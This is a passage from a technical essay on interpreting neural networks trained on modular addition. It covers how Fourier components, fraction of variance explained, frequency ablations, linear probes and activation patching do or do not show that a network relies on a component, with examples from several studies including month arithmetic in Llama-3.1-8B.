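Their remedy is to fit several models to the same data, measure how much of the explainable variance each one accounts for, and test whether the differences are statistically reliable. This works for the clock and pizza formulas because they make different predictions. The clock formula's FVE of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing that the pizza formula reaches 99% on the same logits.

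Comparing models by the variance they explain doesn't work when the models can produce exactly the same patterns. Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss the "feature fallacy", in which researchers take a model's success as support for its particular features even though other features would fit equally well. The trace of the standard representation and the count of shared cosets are an example, since no measurement of the logits can distinguish them. Researchers then have to compare the models on something else, such as the values of individual neurons within a coset.

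## What should be done with frequencies that explain little?

When a fit explains 95% of a signal's variance, the remaining 5% is usually scattered across many minor frequencies. Discarding these as noise, as researchers often do, can be a mistake. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network in which a frequency that explained a few percent of the variance in each neuron's input determined which formula best fitted the output.

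### Harmonics, leftovers and working terms

A frequency that explains little of the variance can be a harmonic that the ReLU creates automatically, a remnant of memorised examples or noise, or a component that helps the network answer.

Harmonics are multiples of a neuron's own frequency. The bend in the ReLU produces them even when the neuron's input contains a single frequency. In the idealised neuron ReLU(cos wa + cos wb), the doubled frequency explains about 3% of the variance. He and colleagues showed that accuracy doesn't depend on the harmonics' exact sizes. It stayed perfect when they replaced the ReLU with squaring, which produces nothing above the doubled frequency.

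The spectrum of the neuron's weighted sum, taken before the ReLU, separates harmonics that the ReLU adds from those that training put into the weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found harmonics in the weights themselves. The weights in its ReLU networks looked more like square waves than those in networks with other activation functions, because they had a much stronger component at three times the main frequency. A perfect square wave has 81% of its variance at the main frequency and 9% at three times that frequency, so a one-frequency fit to such weights would miss a good deal of variance that the ReLU did not add.

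Frequencies that explain little are easiest to study when a network has to memorise something. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) gave 35% of the training pairs random wrong answers. Their network, which squares its weighted sums, memorised these answers and still got nearly all held-out pairs right. Some neurons had weights concentrated at a single frequency, and others had weights spread over many. Pruning the spread-out neurons made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong answers but didn't lower its accuracy on held-out pairs. Pruning the concentrated neurons first did the reverse.

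The separation is less clean in ReLU networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. They found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights, kept that frequency in its input and output weights, and deleted the rest. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A network built only from the deleted parts could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but got few held-out pairs right. Pruning whole neurons improved held-out accuracy much less, so the addition rule and the memorised labels must largely share neurons.

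Liu and Lu point out that this is not a strict decomposition. The ReLU acts on the sum of both parts, so the outputs of the two partial networks don't add up to the original network's output.

A term the network uses can explain as little variance as a harmonic or a leftover, because variance is measured in each neuron separately and later layers add neurons together. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to a logit, and 3% of each one's variance is remainder. The sum of the remainders has 100 times the variance of a single remainder if they are uncorrelated, and 10,000 times if they are perfectly correlated. Much of the neurons' main variance may cancel in the same sum, as the waves in a alone and b alone do in modular addition, so a term with 3% of each neuron's variance can affect the logit more than a term with 70%.

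### What happened when Nanda and colleagues removed the remainder

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the transformer with p = 113 by replacing parts of its internal signal with the fitted waves and measuring the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The table gives the loss in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss | Relative change |
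|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | |
| Replace 433 neurons with their one-frequency fits | 2.48 | +3% |
| Keep only the sum components at key frequencies in the neurons | 0.55 | −77% |
| Keep only the ten directions of the neuron layer that the output weights use | 1.19 | −50% |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.72 | −70% |
| Replace the logits with five fitted waves in a+b−c | 0.47 | −80% |

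Each one-frequency fit may leave out up to 15% of its neuron's variance. The most direct evidence about this remainder is that replacing all 433 neurons with their fits at once raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy.

Keeping only the sum components is far more drastic, and in the idealised neuron it would delete almost nine tenths of the variance. Most of that variance is in large waves that count as explained under the one-frequency fit. The improvement fits the claim that the output weights need only the waves in a+b. It also shows that a component's size in a neuron is a poor predictor of its value to the output.

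Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the 51 minor ones did no harm. The same held for whole groups of frequencies in their four transformers trained from other random starts. Removing all the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

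The percentages make the improvements look larger than they are. A loss of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ means that the right answer's logit is about 15 above all the others combined, and the 70% reduction is equivalent to widening that gap by 1.2. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the signal that bypasses the neurons with its average, the loss tripled to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, and they considered this small enough to ignore. By the same standard, a drop to a third is also small. The tests do show that the minor frequencies aren't needed in this network's logits.

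### Restricted and excluded loss

Researchers can repeat the same removals throughout training to follow how a network moves from memorising to using waves. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures for this.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies. In practice they kept the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five frequencies, 20 terms in all. It measures how well the network could do with those waves alone.
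- **Excluded loss** is the loss after deleting the key frequencies from the logits and keeping everything else. It measures how well the network can do without them.

They computed excluded loss on the training pairs. On held-out pairs it would be high throughout, because the network can't answer them early in training and later answers them using the waves that the measure deletes. On training pairs, the network can also succeed by memorising. A memorised table of answers should be spread over the whole spectrum. If it were spread evenly over the 12,768 non-constant components, deleting the 40 at the key frequencies would remove only about 0.3% of its variance. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory and rises when it starts to rely on the key frequencies.

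During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although training and test losses were flat. The waves were forming while memorisation still dominated the output. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights also dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay was removing the memorised solution then. In a network trained without weight decay, excluded loss didn't rise and the network never grokked.

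Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which a researcher can identify only after training. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that avoids this requirement by deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn and reporting the highest loss. This version gave broadly similar curves.

### A small frequency with a job

Yip and colleagues studied a constant-attention transformer trained on addition modulo 59, which answered all 3,481 pairs correctly. Its key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of the 512 neurons, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variance of the weighted sum before the ReLU and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights.

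The clock formula fitted the logits with an R² of 0.98, compared with only 0.86 for the pizza formula. This was unexpected, because a network like this should run the pizza algorithm, and the main frequencies alone lead to the pizza formula.

The explanation lies in the few percent of variance that the main frequency doesn't account for. The second-largest frequency in a neuron's input was almost always double the main one. Neurons with main frequency 12 also contained frequency 24, and neurons with main frequency 22 also contained 15, which is equivalent to 44 when p is 59. The phase of the doubled wave was about half a turn more than twice the phase of the main wave.

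The effect on the logits takes four steps to derive. Let φ be the phase of the neuron's main wave and β the amplitude of the doubled wave relative to it. Up to scale, the neuron's weighted sum is

z = cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) − β·[cos(2wa+2φ) + cos(2wb+2φ)],

where the minus sign comes from the half turn. The neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc+2φ).

1. Turn each sum of cosines into a product: z = 2cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) − 2β·cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b) + 2φ).
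2. Split the activation into two halves, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.
3. Multiply the linear half, z/2, by the output weight and average over neurons with evenly spread φ. The main wave contains φ and the output weight contains 2φ, so their product averages to zero. The doubled wave also contains 2φ, so it survives and contributes −(β/2)·cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. Do the same for |z|/2. The absolute value gives the main wave a component in 2φ, which contributes (2/3π)·|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)), the pizza formula. A small doubled wave barely changes this half.

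The logits are therefore proportional to

[ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − r·cos(w(a−b)) ] · cos(w(a+b−c)), with r = 3πβ/4.

The new term has the same form as the scores from the partner circles that Zhong and colleagues found, but here it comes from the same neurons. It adds its full strength r when a and b are half a turn apart, which is exactly where the pizza factor is zero. It subtracts r when a equals b, but the pizza factor is then at its maximum of 1, which is large enough to offset the loss.

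The doubled wave can do this even when it is small. Setting β to 0.157 gives it 2.4% of the variance of the neuron's input and makes r 0.37. With these values, the clock formula should fit the logits with an R² of 0.985 and the pizza formula with an R² of 0.86, very close to what Yip and colleagues measured. β was chosen to match these results, but a single value reproduces both and agrees with the 96% of the variance in the main frequency. At frequency 12, a = 30 and b = 3 are almost exactly half a turn apart, and the doubled wave raises the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) for this pair from 0.03 to 0.40.

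The doubled wave becomes more influential on the way to the output. Its amplitude starts at 16% of the main wave's and ends at 37% of the pizza term's. It passes through the linear half of the ReLU at full strength, while the main wave reaches the logits only through the nonlinear half.

Yip and colleagues supported this account by separating the two halves in the trained network. With the absolute-value half alone, the pizza formula's R² rose to 0.99 and the clock formula's fell to 0.85. They note that the network would still work with only that half, so the doubled frequency appears to widen the margins without being necessary for correct answers. Ablating only the doubled frequency would measure how much the loss depends on it.

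The pattern appears in more than one network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. In about 84% of neurons, the second-largest frequency was double the main one. Since p = 59 leaves 28 other frequencies, one chosen at random would be double the main one about 4% of the time. The doubled wave's phase was also approximately twice the main phase plus half a turn, with an R² above 0.9 for most combinations of model and frequency.

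Phases help distinguish meaningful components from leftovers, because there is no reason to expect a leftover component's phase to be related to the main wave's. In the main model, the fourth-largest component of the neurons' inputs showed no such relation.

### The same term looks different in the logits

A researcher who deleted the minor frequencies from this network's logits, as in the restricted loss, would probably not notice the doubled frequency's contribution. The new term can be rewritten as

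cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½cos(2wa−wc) + ½cos(2wb−wc),

so in the logits it consists of waves of frequency 2k in a alone and in b alone. The pizza formula contains the same waves with the opposite sign, because |cos(w(a−b)/2)| has a component in cos(w(a−b)) with coefficient 0.42. The doubled frequency does its job by cancelling them. The better it works, the less variance the logits have at 2k, and deleting 2k from the logits then changes almost nothing.

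The deletion would improve even a pure pizza network. If no key frequency is double another, keeping only the key frequencies turns the pizza formula into (2/π)·cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula on a smaller scale. The pairs the pizza formula can't handle would then get useful scores that the network never produced. So when the loss improves after the deletion, the deleted terms were harmful on balance, but the network may not have computed the remaining formula.

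It is therefore better to test removal at more than one stage. Deleting 2k from the neurons' inputs would remove the correction but leave the waves it was cancelling, so this experiment would test what the correction does.

### What each treatment assumes

Researchers treat minor frequencies in several ways, and each can give a misleading answer if its assumption fails.

| Treatment | Assumption |
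|---|---|
| Drop them, setting their coefficients to zero | Later layers respond normally to a signal without them |
| Set them to their mean | Only their variation between inputs matters |
| Resample them from another input | Later layers may need their usual size, but not their value on this input |
| Keep every frequency above a threshold | Small components are the less useful ones |
| Remove them all as a group | Helpful and harmful terms don't offset each other |

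Dropping a frequency from a complete activation table is the same as setting it to its mean, because every wave except the constant averages to zero. The two differ if inputs are missing, or if the researcher also deletes the constant or targets a whole neuron. Sager and colleagues found that in networks trained with the AdamW optimiser, between 20 and 50 neurons had become active on every input and added a constant to all the logits. Setting these neurons to zero made them look important, but replacing them with their means changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Keeping the constant when dropping frequencies avoids this problem.

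Resampling applies activation patching to the remainder. The researcher keeps the key frequencies from the current input and takes everything else from a different one. If the remainder is random noise, the loss should stay about the same, because resampling only replaces one random value with another, whereas dropping the noise could lower the loss. If the network uses the remainder in its computation, the replacement is wrong for the current input and the loss should rise. Memorisation in the remainder complicates this test, since a remainder taken from a training pair can push the output towards that pair's answer. The researcher should take the whole remainder from a single input, because mixing several would break up terms that work together.

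A variance threshold is easy to apply but hard to justify. A cut-off at 5% of the input variance would remove the doubled frequency in Yip and colleagues' network. A cut-off at 1% would keep it, but could also keep residual frequencies. Whether a small frequency recurs across neurons with related phases is a better criterion for keeping it than its size in any one neuron.

Yip and colleagues also outline a stricter alternative: keep the remainder in the calculation and prove a bound on how much it can change the logits. This avoids assuming that the remainder is harmless, but the bound can be loose. For the main part of their explanation, they proved relative error bounds of 0.48 to 0.70, while the errors they measured by checking every input were 0.03 to 0.05. Those bounds omit several small terms, and the team lists a bound that includes every term as future work.

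### Removing frequencies one at a time

Removing frequencies one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, can miss the combined effect of many frequencies. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 10 and each of 51 minor frequencies contributes 0.3 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 9.7 and barely changes the loss. Removing all 51 turns the lead into a deficit of 5.3, so the network gets the answer wrong.

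When Sager and colleagues removed frequencies at random, the loss in test accuracy grew faster than the number of frequencies removed. Removing two lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Removing six would have lowered it by about 18 points if the losses simply added up, but it lowered it by 38.

For this reason, the single removals by Nanda and colleagues could not have shown by themselves that the 51 minor frequencies were dispensable. Removing them as a group could show this, at least for the logits. But group removal can hide the effect of a useful component if the group also contains harmful ones. The 70% improvement is a net effect, so some of the deleted components may have been helping.

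### Adding frequencies back in order

A curve shows more than either test. The researcher deletes all the frequencies, adds them back one at a time and reports the loss after each addition:

1. Choose the stage of the network, such as the neurons' inputs or the logits, and rank the frequencies there by the variance they explain.
2. Start with the constant alone and add the frequencies in that order, restoring all the terms that belong to each one.
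3. After each addition, record the loss on the training pairs and on the held-out pairs separately.
4. Finish by adding the products of different frequencies, so that the curve ends at the unmodified network.
5. Repeat with the frequencies in random order for comparison.

Restoring frequencies left over from memorisation should lower the training loss but leave the held-out loss unchanged or raise it. Restoring a frequency that the network uses to compute its answer should lower both losses, even if that frequency explains little variance. Restoring noise should lower neither. Restoring a harmonic that is only a by-product of the ReLU should have little effect on either loss, and the harmonic won't appear in a ranking of the frequencies in the neurons' inputs.

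The order in which frequencies are restored affects how much credit each one gets. If two frequencies help only in combination, the drop appears when the second one is restored. Using random orders helps reveal this.

Two points on such a curve are already available for the logits of Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The loss is 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ with only the five key frequencies and 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ with everything restored. The full curve would show whether the loss rises gradually or because of a few components, and whether restoring any minor frequency lowers it.

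Sager and colleagues published the nearest equivalent, a curve of accuracy as more of the strongest frequencies are kept. Keeping only six of the 15 left accuracy 14 percentage points lower under standard training and almost 30 lower under their modified training rule, so calling the other nine negligible would have been wrong. With ten frequencies, accuracy reached 100% under standard training and 93% under the modified rule. Once accuracy reaches 100%, it can't show what the remaining five frequencies contribute, but the loss still could.

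## Does a high value show that the network uses the component?

A high FVE shows that a wave is present in a network's activations. People often go on to say that the network "uses" the wave, which can mean several different things. It helps to separate four claims:

- The wave is present, so it accounts for part of the variance of the activations. FVE measures this.
- The wave is decodable, so a researcher can fit a simple readout that recovers the information it carries, such as a number's last digit.
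- The wave has an effect, so changing it changes the network's output.
- The network relies on the wave, so its answers on the ordinary inputs of a task depend on it.

The first two claims concern only the activations. The other two also depend on what later layers do with the activations, so measuring the activations alone cannot show whether those two claims are true.

### A large wave and a zero weight

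Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 10cos(2π·14a/113) and cos(2π·35a/113). Their variances are 50 and 0.5, so frequency 14 explains 99% of the layer's variance. The network's output is 0 times the first activation plus 1 times the second, so frequency 14 has no effect on the output.

Frequency 14 is present, and dividing the first activation by 10 decodes it perfectly. But changing it cannot affect the output, which depends only on the frequency that explains 1% of the variance.

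Looking for zero weights isn't enough to catch this problem. Suppose instead that both neurons contain the large wave, with the small wave added in one and subtracted in the other:

- x₁ = 10cos(2π·14a/113) + cos(2π·35a/113)
- x₂ = 10cos(2π·14a/113) − cos(2π·35a/113).

If the output is x₁ − x₂, the large frequency-14 waves cancel and only 2cos(2π·35a/113) remains. Frequency 14 therefore has no effect on the output, even though it explains 99% of the variance of each neuron and both neurons have large outgoing weights. Ablating a whole neuron would also be misleading, because if we set x₁ to zero, nothing cancels the large wave in x₂. That wave then dominates the output and makes frequency 14 look essential, although removing frequency 14 from both neurons at once leaves the output unchanged.

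### Waves and neurons that the output hardly depends on

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, six frequencies stand out in the embedding, but only five of them, the key frequencies, play a significant part later in the network. The sixth has no apparent use, but a researcher who looked only at the embedding would have counted it as a key frequency.

There is good but indirect evidence that the network doesn't use the sixth frequency. This frequency has no significant weight in the map from neurons to logits, and deleting any frequency outside the key five from the logits did not hurt performance. However, a ReLU can turn one frequency into its double, so the sixth frequency in the embedding could in principle affect the output at a different frequency. Deleting it from the embedding would test this.

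Whole neurons can also have little influence. Sager and colleagues call a neuron nearly unused if the length of its vector of outgoing weights is less than a tenth of the layer's average. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer of their standard network meet this definition. A mean FVE over the layer would count each of them as much as a neuron that strongly affects the answer.

To summarise a layer, they use the participation ratio, (Σaⱼ)² / (n·Σaⱼ²), where aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector and n is the number of neurons. Multiplying the ratio by n gives an effective number of neurons. In the first example above, where the outgoing weights are 0 and 1, the ratio is 1/2 and the effective number is 1. The standard network has an effective number of about 154.

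Outgoing weights can mislead too, because they depend on the neuron's scale. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, but the neuron looks less important by this measure. The same rescaling distorts pooled FVE in the opposite direction, because it makes the neuron's variance, and so its weight in the pooled value, 100 times as large.

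Sager and colleagues therefore checked their result with two other measures. One multiplies each neuron's outgoing length by its average absolute activation, which cancels the rescaling. The other removes one neuron at a time and records the average change in the correct answer's logit. These measures gave participation ratios of 0.34 and 0.42, compared with 0.60 for outgoing weights alone, so the computation is even more concentrated than the weights are. Pruning also indicates concentration, because test accuracy stayed above 90% until they had removed the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing lengths.

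A network may rely on a neuron for one task but not for another. After learning addition, the network needed 652 passes through the data to learn subtraction. Without the nearly unused neurons, it needed 1,204, although removing them hadn't affected its accuracy on addition.

### Strong waves that a linear readout can't use

*Convergent Evolution* examines whether a number's remainder after division by T can be decoded from its embedding when the Fourier component is present. It tests this with a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of the embedding for each possible remainder and picks the remainder with the highest sum. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit.

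The paper's main theorem compares this task with the Fourier spectrum. Suppose T divides N, and the numbers 0 to N−1 are grouped by their remainder when divided by T. The embeddings' total variance is the variance between group averages plus the variance within groups. Waves that repeat every T numbers have the same value throughout a group, and together they can reproduce any pattern of group averages. Their combined share of the variance is therefore the between-group variance divided by the total.

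The theorem has two parts:

1. If these waves have no power, no linear probe can find the remainder better than chance.
2. However much power they have, there are embeddings for which no linear probe does more than slightly better than chance.

For the first part, zero power means that all the groups have the same average, so the predictions of the best logistic regression on the full set of numbers don't depend on the embedding. A boundary placed by hand can occasionally do better. If four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1 and four odd numbers all have 0, both averages are zero, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight correctly. It is therefore safest to read the "necessary" half of the theorem as applying to probes fitted by standard methods.

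In the proof of the second part, each number has the form n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts complete blocks of T. Its embedding is the single number A·r + B·m. The constant A sets the power of the repeating waves. Increasing B leaves that power unchanged but spreads out the numbers that share a remainder, until the groups overlap so much that a linear probe can hardly distinguish them.

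Power is an absolute amount here, and the waves' share of the variance falls as B grows, so this construction doesn't show that a probe can fail when the FVE is high. The simpler embedding cos(2πn/10) does show this. Waves of period 10 explain 100% of its variance, but 3 and 7 have identical embeddings. The ten last digits share only six different values, so no probe could identify the last digit more than 60% of the time.

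The direction of the remaining variance matters more than its amount. Consider two embeddings with two coordinates each, where the first coordinate carries a number's parity:

| | Parity signal | Other variance in the same coordinate | Variance in the second coordinate | FVE of period 2 | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding | ±1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% | almost 100% |
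| Second embedding | ±3 | 100 | 0.01 | 8% | about 62% |

The accuracies are calculated on the assumption that the other variation is normally distributed. The second embedding has nine times as much power at period 2 as the first, but its noise lies in the same direction as the signal.

*Convergent Evolution* found the same thing in trained language models. It compared a transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Each had about 300 million parameters and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. Both models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer's probe scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. The LSTM's probe stayed at chance, although its power at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The highest ratio of between-group to within-group variance along any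 direction was about a hundredth as large in the LSTM as in the transformer.

The peaks appear even without a network, when each number is represented only by how often it occurs in the training text, presumably because round numbers are common. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn according to those frequencies. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks, but its probe did no better than chance.

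The paper names Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. That is a little unfair, since both groups also removed frequencies and measured how much performance fell. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the information. Each number from 0 to 999 has its own token, so later layers could look up its last digit without any linear pattern. Conversely, a network doesn't necessarily use information that can be decoded from it. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's refit test, new output weights could extract the answers well before the network's own weights did.

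### Months on a circle, added as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate halfway round a circle of months, as one might expect if it represents the months that way.

The model does have a circle of months, which Feucht and colleagues recovered from the activations at the month's own token across layers. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, but information about the answer had already appeared at that token by layer 18.

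To find what the model was computing at layer 18, the researchers searched for small sets of directions that carry the month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They optimized the directions so that copying that part of the activation from one prompt into another would change the answer as predicted. Just before the neurons of layer 18, with eight directions for each quantity, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of tests for the month and 98% for the number to add. Just after those neurons, the answer was separable but the month no longer was.

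They then copied activations between different tasks:

- Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.
- Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

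The second experiment is strong evidence against addition on a 12-month circle. Both 9 and 21 correspond to September, and every wave that repeats after 12 months has the same value for both, yet activations from questions with these two sums produced different numbers. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (10 + 20 = 30), copying its activation into an addition problem often produced the correct sum.

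The sums do have Fourier components, but with the periods of ordinary decimal arithmetic. Probes trained only on addition detected waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18, and the shorter periods also appeared clearly in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues traced them to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, chosen because their outgoing weights point largely into the directions that carry the sum. The neurons fall into separate groups by period, and each group's combined output points to the angle of the sum on the circle for its period. Many of the neurons multiply a signal from one input by a signal from the other, as the clock algorithm requires.

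The table gives the model's accuracy when they altered these neurons.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | The 28 with signs flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, adding 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

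On the months task, zeroing these 28 neurons lowers accuracy by 44 percentage points, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowers it by 3, so the larger drop is unlikely to be a general effect of zeroing neurons. But the remaining accuracy of 37% is still far above chance, so the model has some other way of getting answers, at least for the easier questions.

Flipping the signs is a particularly useful test because it leaves every neuron's variance and FVE unchanged. Accuracy still falls to 15%, so later layers depend on the waves' signs as well as their presence. Some of the drop may occur because the flipped signals conflict with one another. Flipping a sign moves the signal half a turn around its circle. That is a shift of 5 on the circle of period 10, but a shift of 2.5 on the circle of period 5, which matches no whole number.

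The experiments rule out the obvious reading of the circle of months, that the model adds months by moving around it. The model could still use the circle to recognise August before converting it to 8, and Feucht and colleagues didn't study how 14 becomes February. The numbering of weekdays also remains unclear, because their patching results fit best when Monday counts as 5.

### Simple features take up more variance

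Even when a network relies on two features equally, one can explain far more variance than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks that had to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is modular addition with p = 2. The wave for the hard fact is cos(πs), which is 1 when the sum s is even and −1 when it is odd.

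The networks learned both features perfectly, including on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, both features play the same role, since one more linear step turns each into an answer. But *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also be represented in more ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns. Rarer features also explained less variance, even when the network handled them perfectly. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, so a rise during training needn't mean that the network is getting better at anything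 related to that feature.

The rule has exceptions. In one kind of image network, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With some combinations of training settings, the harder feature explained slightly more variance.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the low-variance feature affected the network's answers. They took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse the network's answers about either feature without changing its other answers. Reversing the hard feature took a much smaller change, as we would expect if its two groups of activations lie closer together.

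In modular addition, no frequency is simpler than another when the inputs are one-hot and p is prime, because relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. But waves that depend on a alone are simpler than waves in a+b, which require combining two inputs. That fits the idealised ReLU neuron, whose single-input waves explain far more variance than its useful sum component.

The follow-up argues that many standard analyses treat variance as a proxy for importance and so inherit this bias. It instead counts a pattern as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing it alters behaviour as expected. Its extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The system's internal values look patternless to anyone without the key, but they contain everything the calculation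 needs.

### When removing one frequency does nothing

A network can rely on a frequency even if ablating it leaves accuracy unchanged. Rangamani (2025) gives an example in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*. A recurrent network trained on addition modulo 113 had the same six prominent frequencies in its embedding, hidden states and output weights. Rangamani removed them from the output weights, first one at a time and then cumulatively.

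| Frequency | Accuracy with only this one removed | Accuracy with this and all those above removed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

With all six frequencies removed, the network's accuracy is one in 113, the same as guessing. Someone who removed only one frequency at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them matters, because each gives the right answer a high score and the others can usually make up for the missing one.

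This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that removing a single key frequency hurts performance, because they measured loss, which rises when the correct answer's lead over the others shrinks, even if every answer stays correct. A researcher who reports only accuracy after single ablations can easily miss a component's contribution. Rangamani's cumulative figures come from only one of the 720 possible orders of removal.

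Some of the variation in the same network seems to do nothing. Twelve directions of the embedding, two for each frequency, are enough for perfect accuracy. When Rangamani kept only the less prominent directions of the weight matrices, accuracy fell to chance.

### Training a model to have cleaner waves

Another way to test whether the model uses the waves is to make them cleaner and see whether it improves. Todd, Haklay and colleagues did this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B, which initially answered 36.3% of questions about months with sums up to 96 correctly. They froze the model and trained a small set of added weights. The training only pushed the activations at layer 18 towards ideal circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the month and the number to add, and never rewarded correct answers.

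Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from the best ordinary training on the answers to the same questions. Ordinary training also made the decimal waves cleaner, although it did not directly target them. The R² of the sum's waves at layer 18 rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods.

A further experiment complicates this apparently strong evidence that cleaner waves cause better answers. Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles from the trained model into the original one without changing its other activations. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most during training recovered most of the improvement. So the training must have changed something outside the circles that the model also needs.

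They repeated the study with line breaking, where Llama-3.1-8B tracks the number of characters on a line with a helix-like curve. The table shows how well an ideal helix fits individual tokens, alongside the average error in placing line breaks.

| Model | R² of the ideal helix | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

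Both kinds of training helped, but the model with by far the cleanest helix wasn't the most accurate. Copying the improved helix into the original model reduced its error only to 12.9 characters. Removing the curve's three main directions from the original model sharply increased its error, so the model does rely on the curve. But a higher R² isn't a reliable measure of how well a model does the task.

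### What interventions can miss and what they can create

Interventions give the best evidence that a network relies on a component, but they can overstate or understate that reliance. A backup pathway can hide a component's importance, as in Rangamani's network, so researchers usually remove components in groups. This is harder in a language model, because the researcher may not know where the backup is. Llama still answered 37% of month questions without the 28 addition neurons, and those answers could come from other neurons in the same layer or from a different part of the model.

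Conversely, an intervention can make an unused connection look used if it produces activations that never arise naturally. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 50), where x = 10cos(2πka/p). Since x never exceeds 10, the neuron always outputs zero and the network doesn't rely on this connection. If a researcher multiplies the wave by 10, x reaches 100 and the neuron becomes active. The output changes, but only because the intervention activated a connection that the network never normally uses.

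This concern applies to one of Feucht and colleagues' experiments. To steer the model's answer, they moved its activation on each decimal circle to the angle of a chosen sum. They also had to make the circles ten times as large as in the original run. Ten times the amplitude means 100 times the variance, so a component that normally explains 1% of the variance would explain about half of it. With this multiplier, steering usually produced the intended month when they averaged over prompts, but results for individual prompts were less consistent. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

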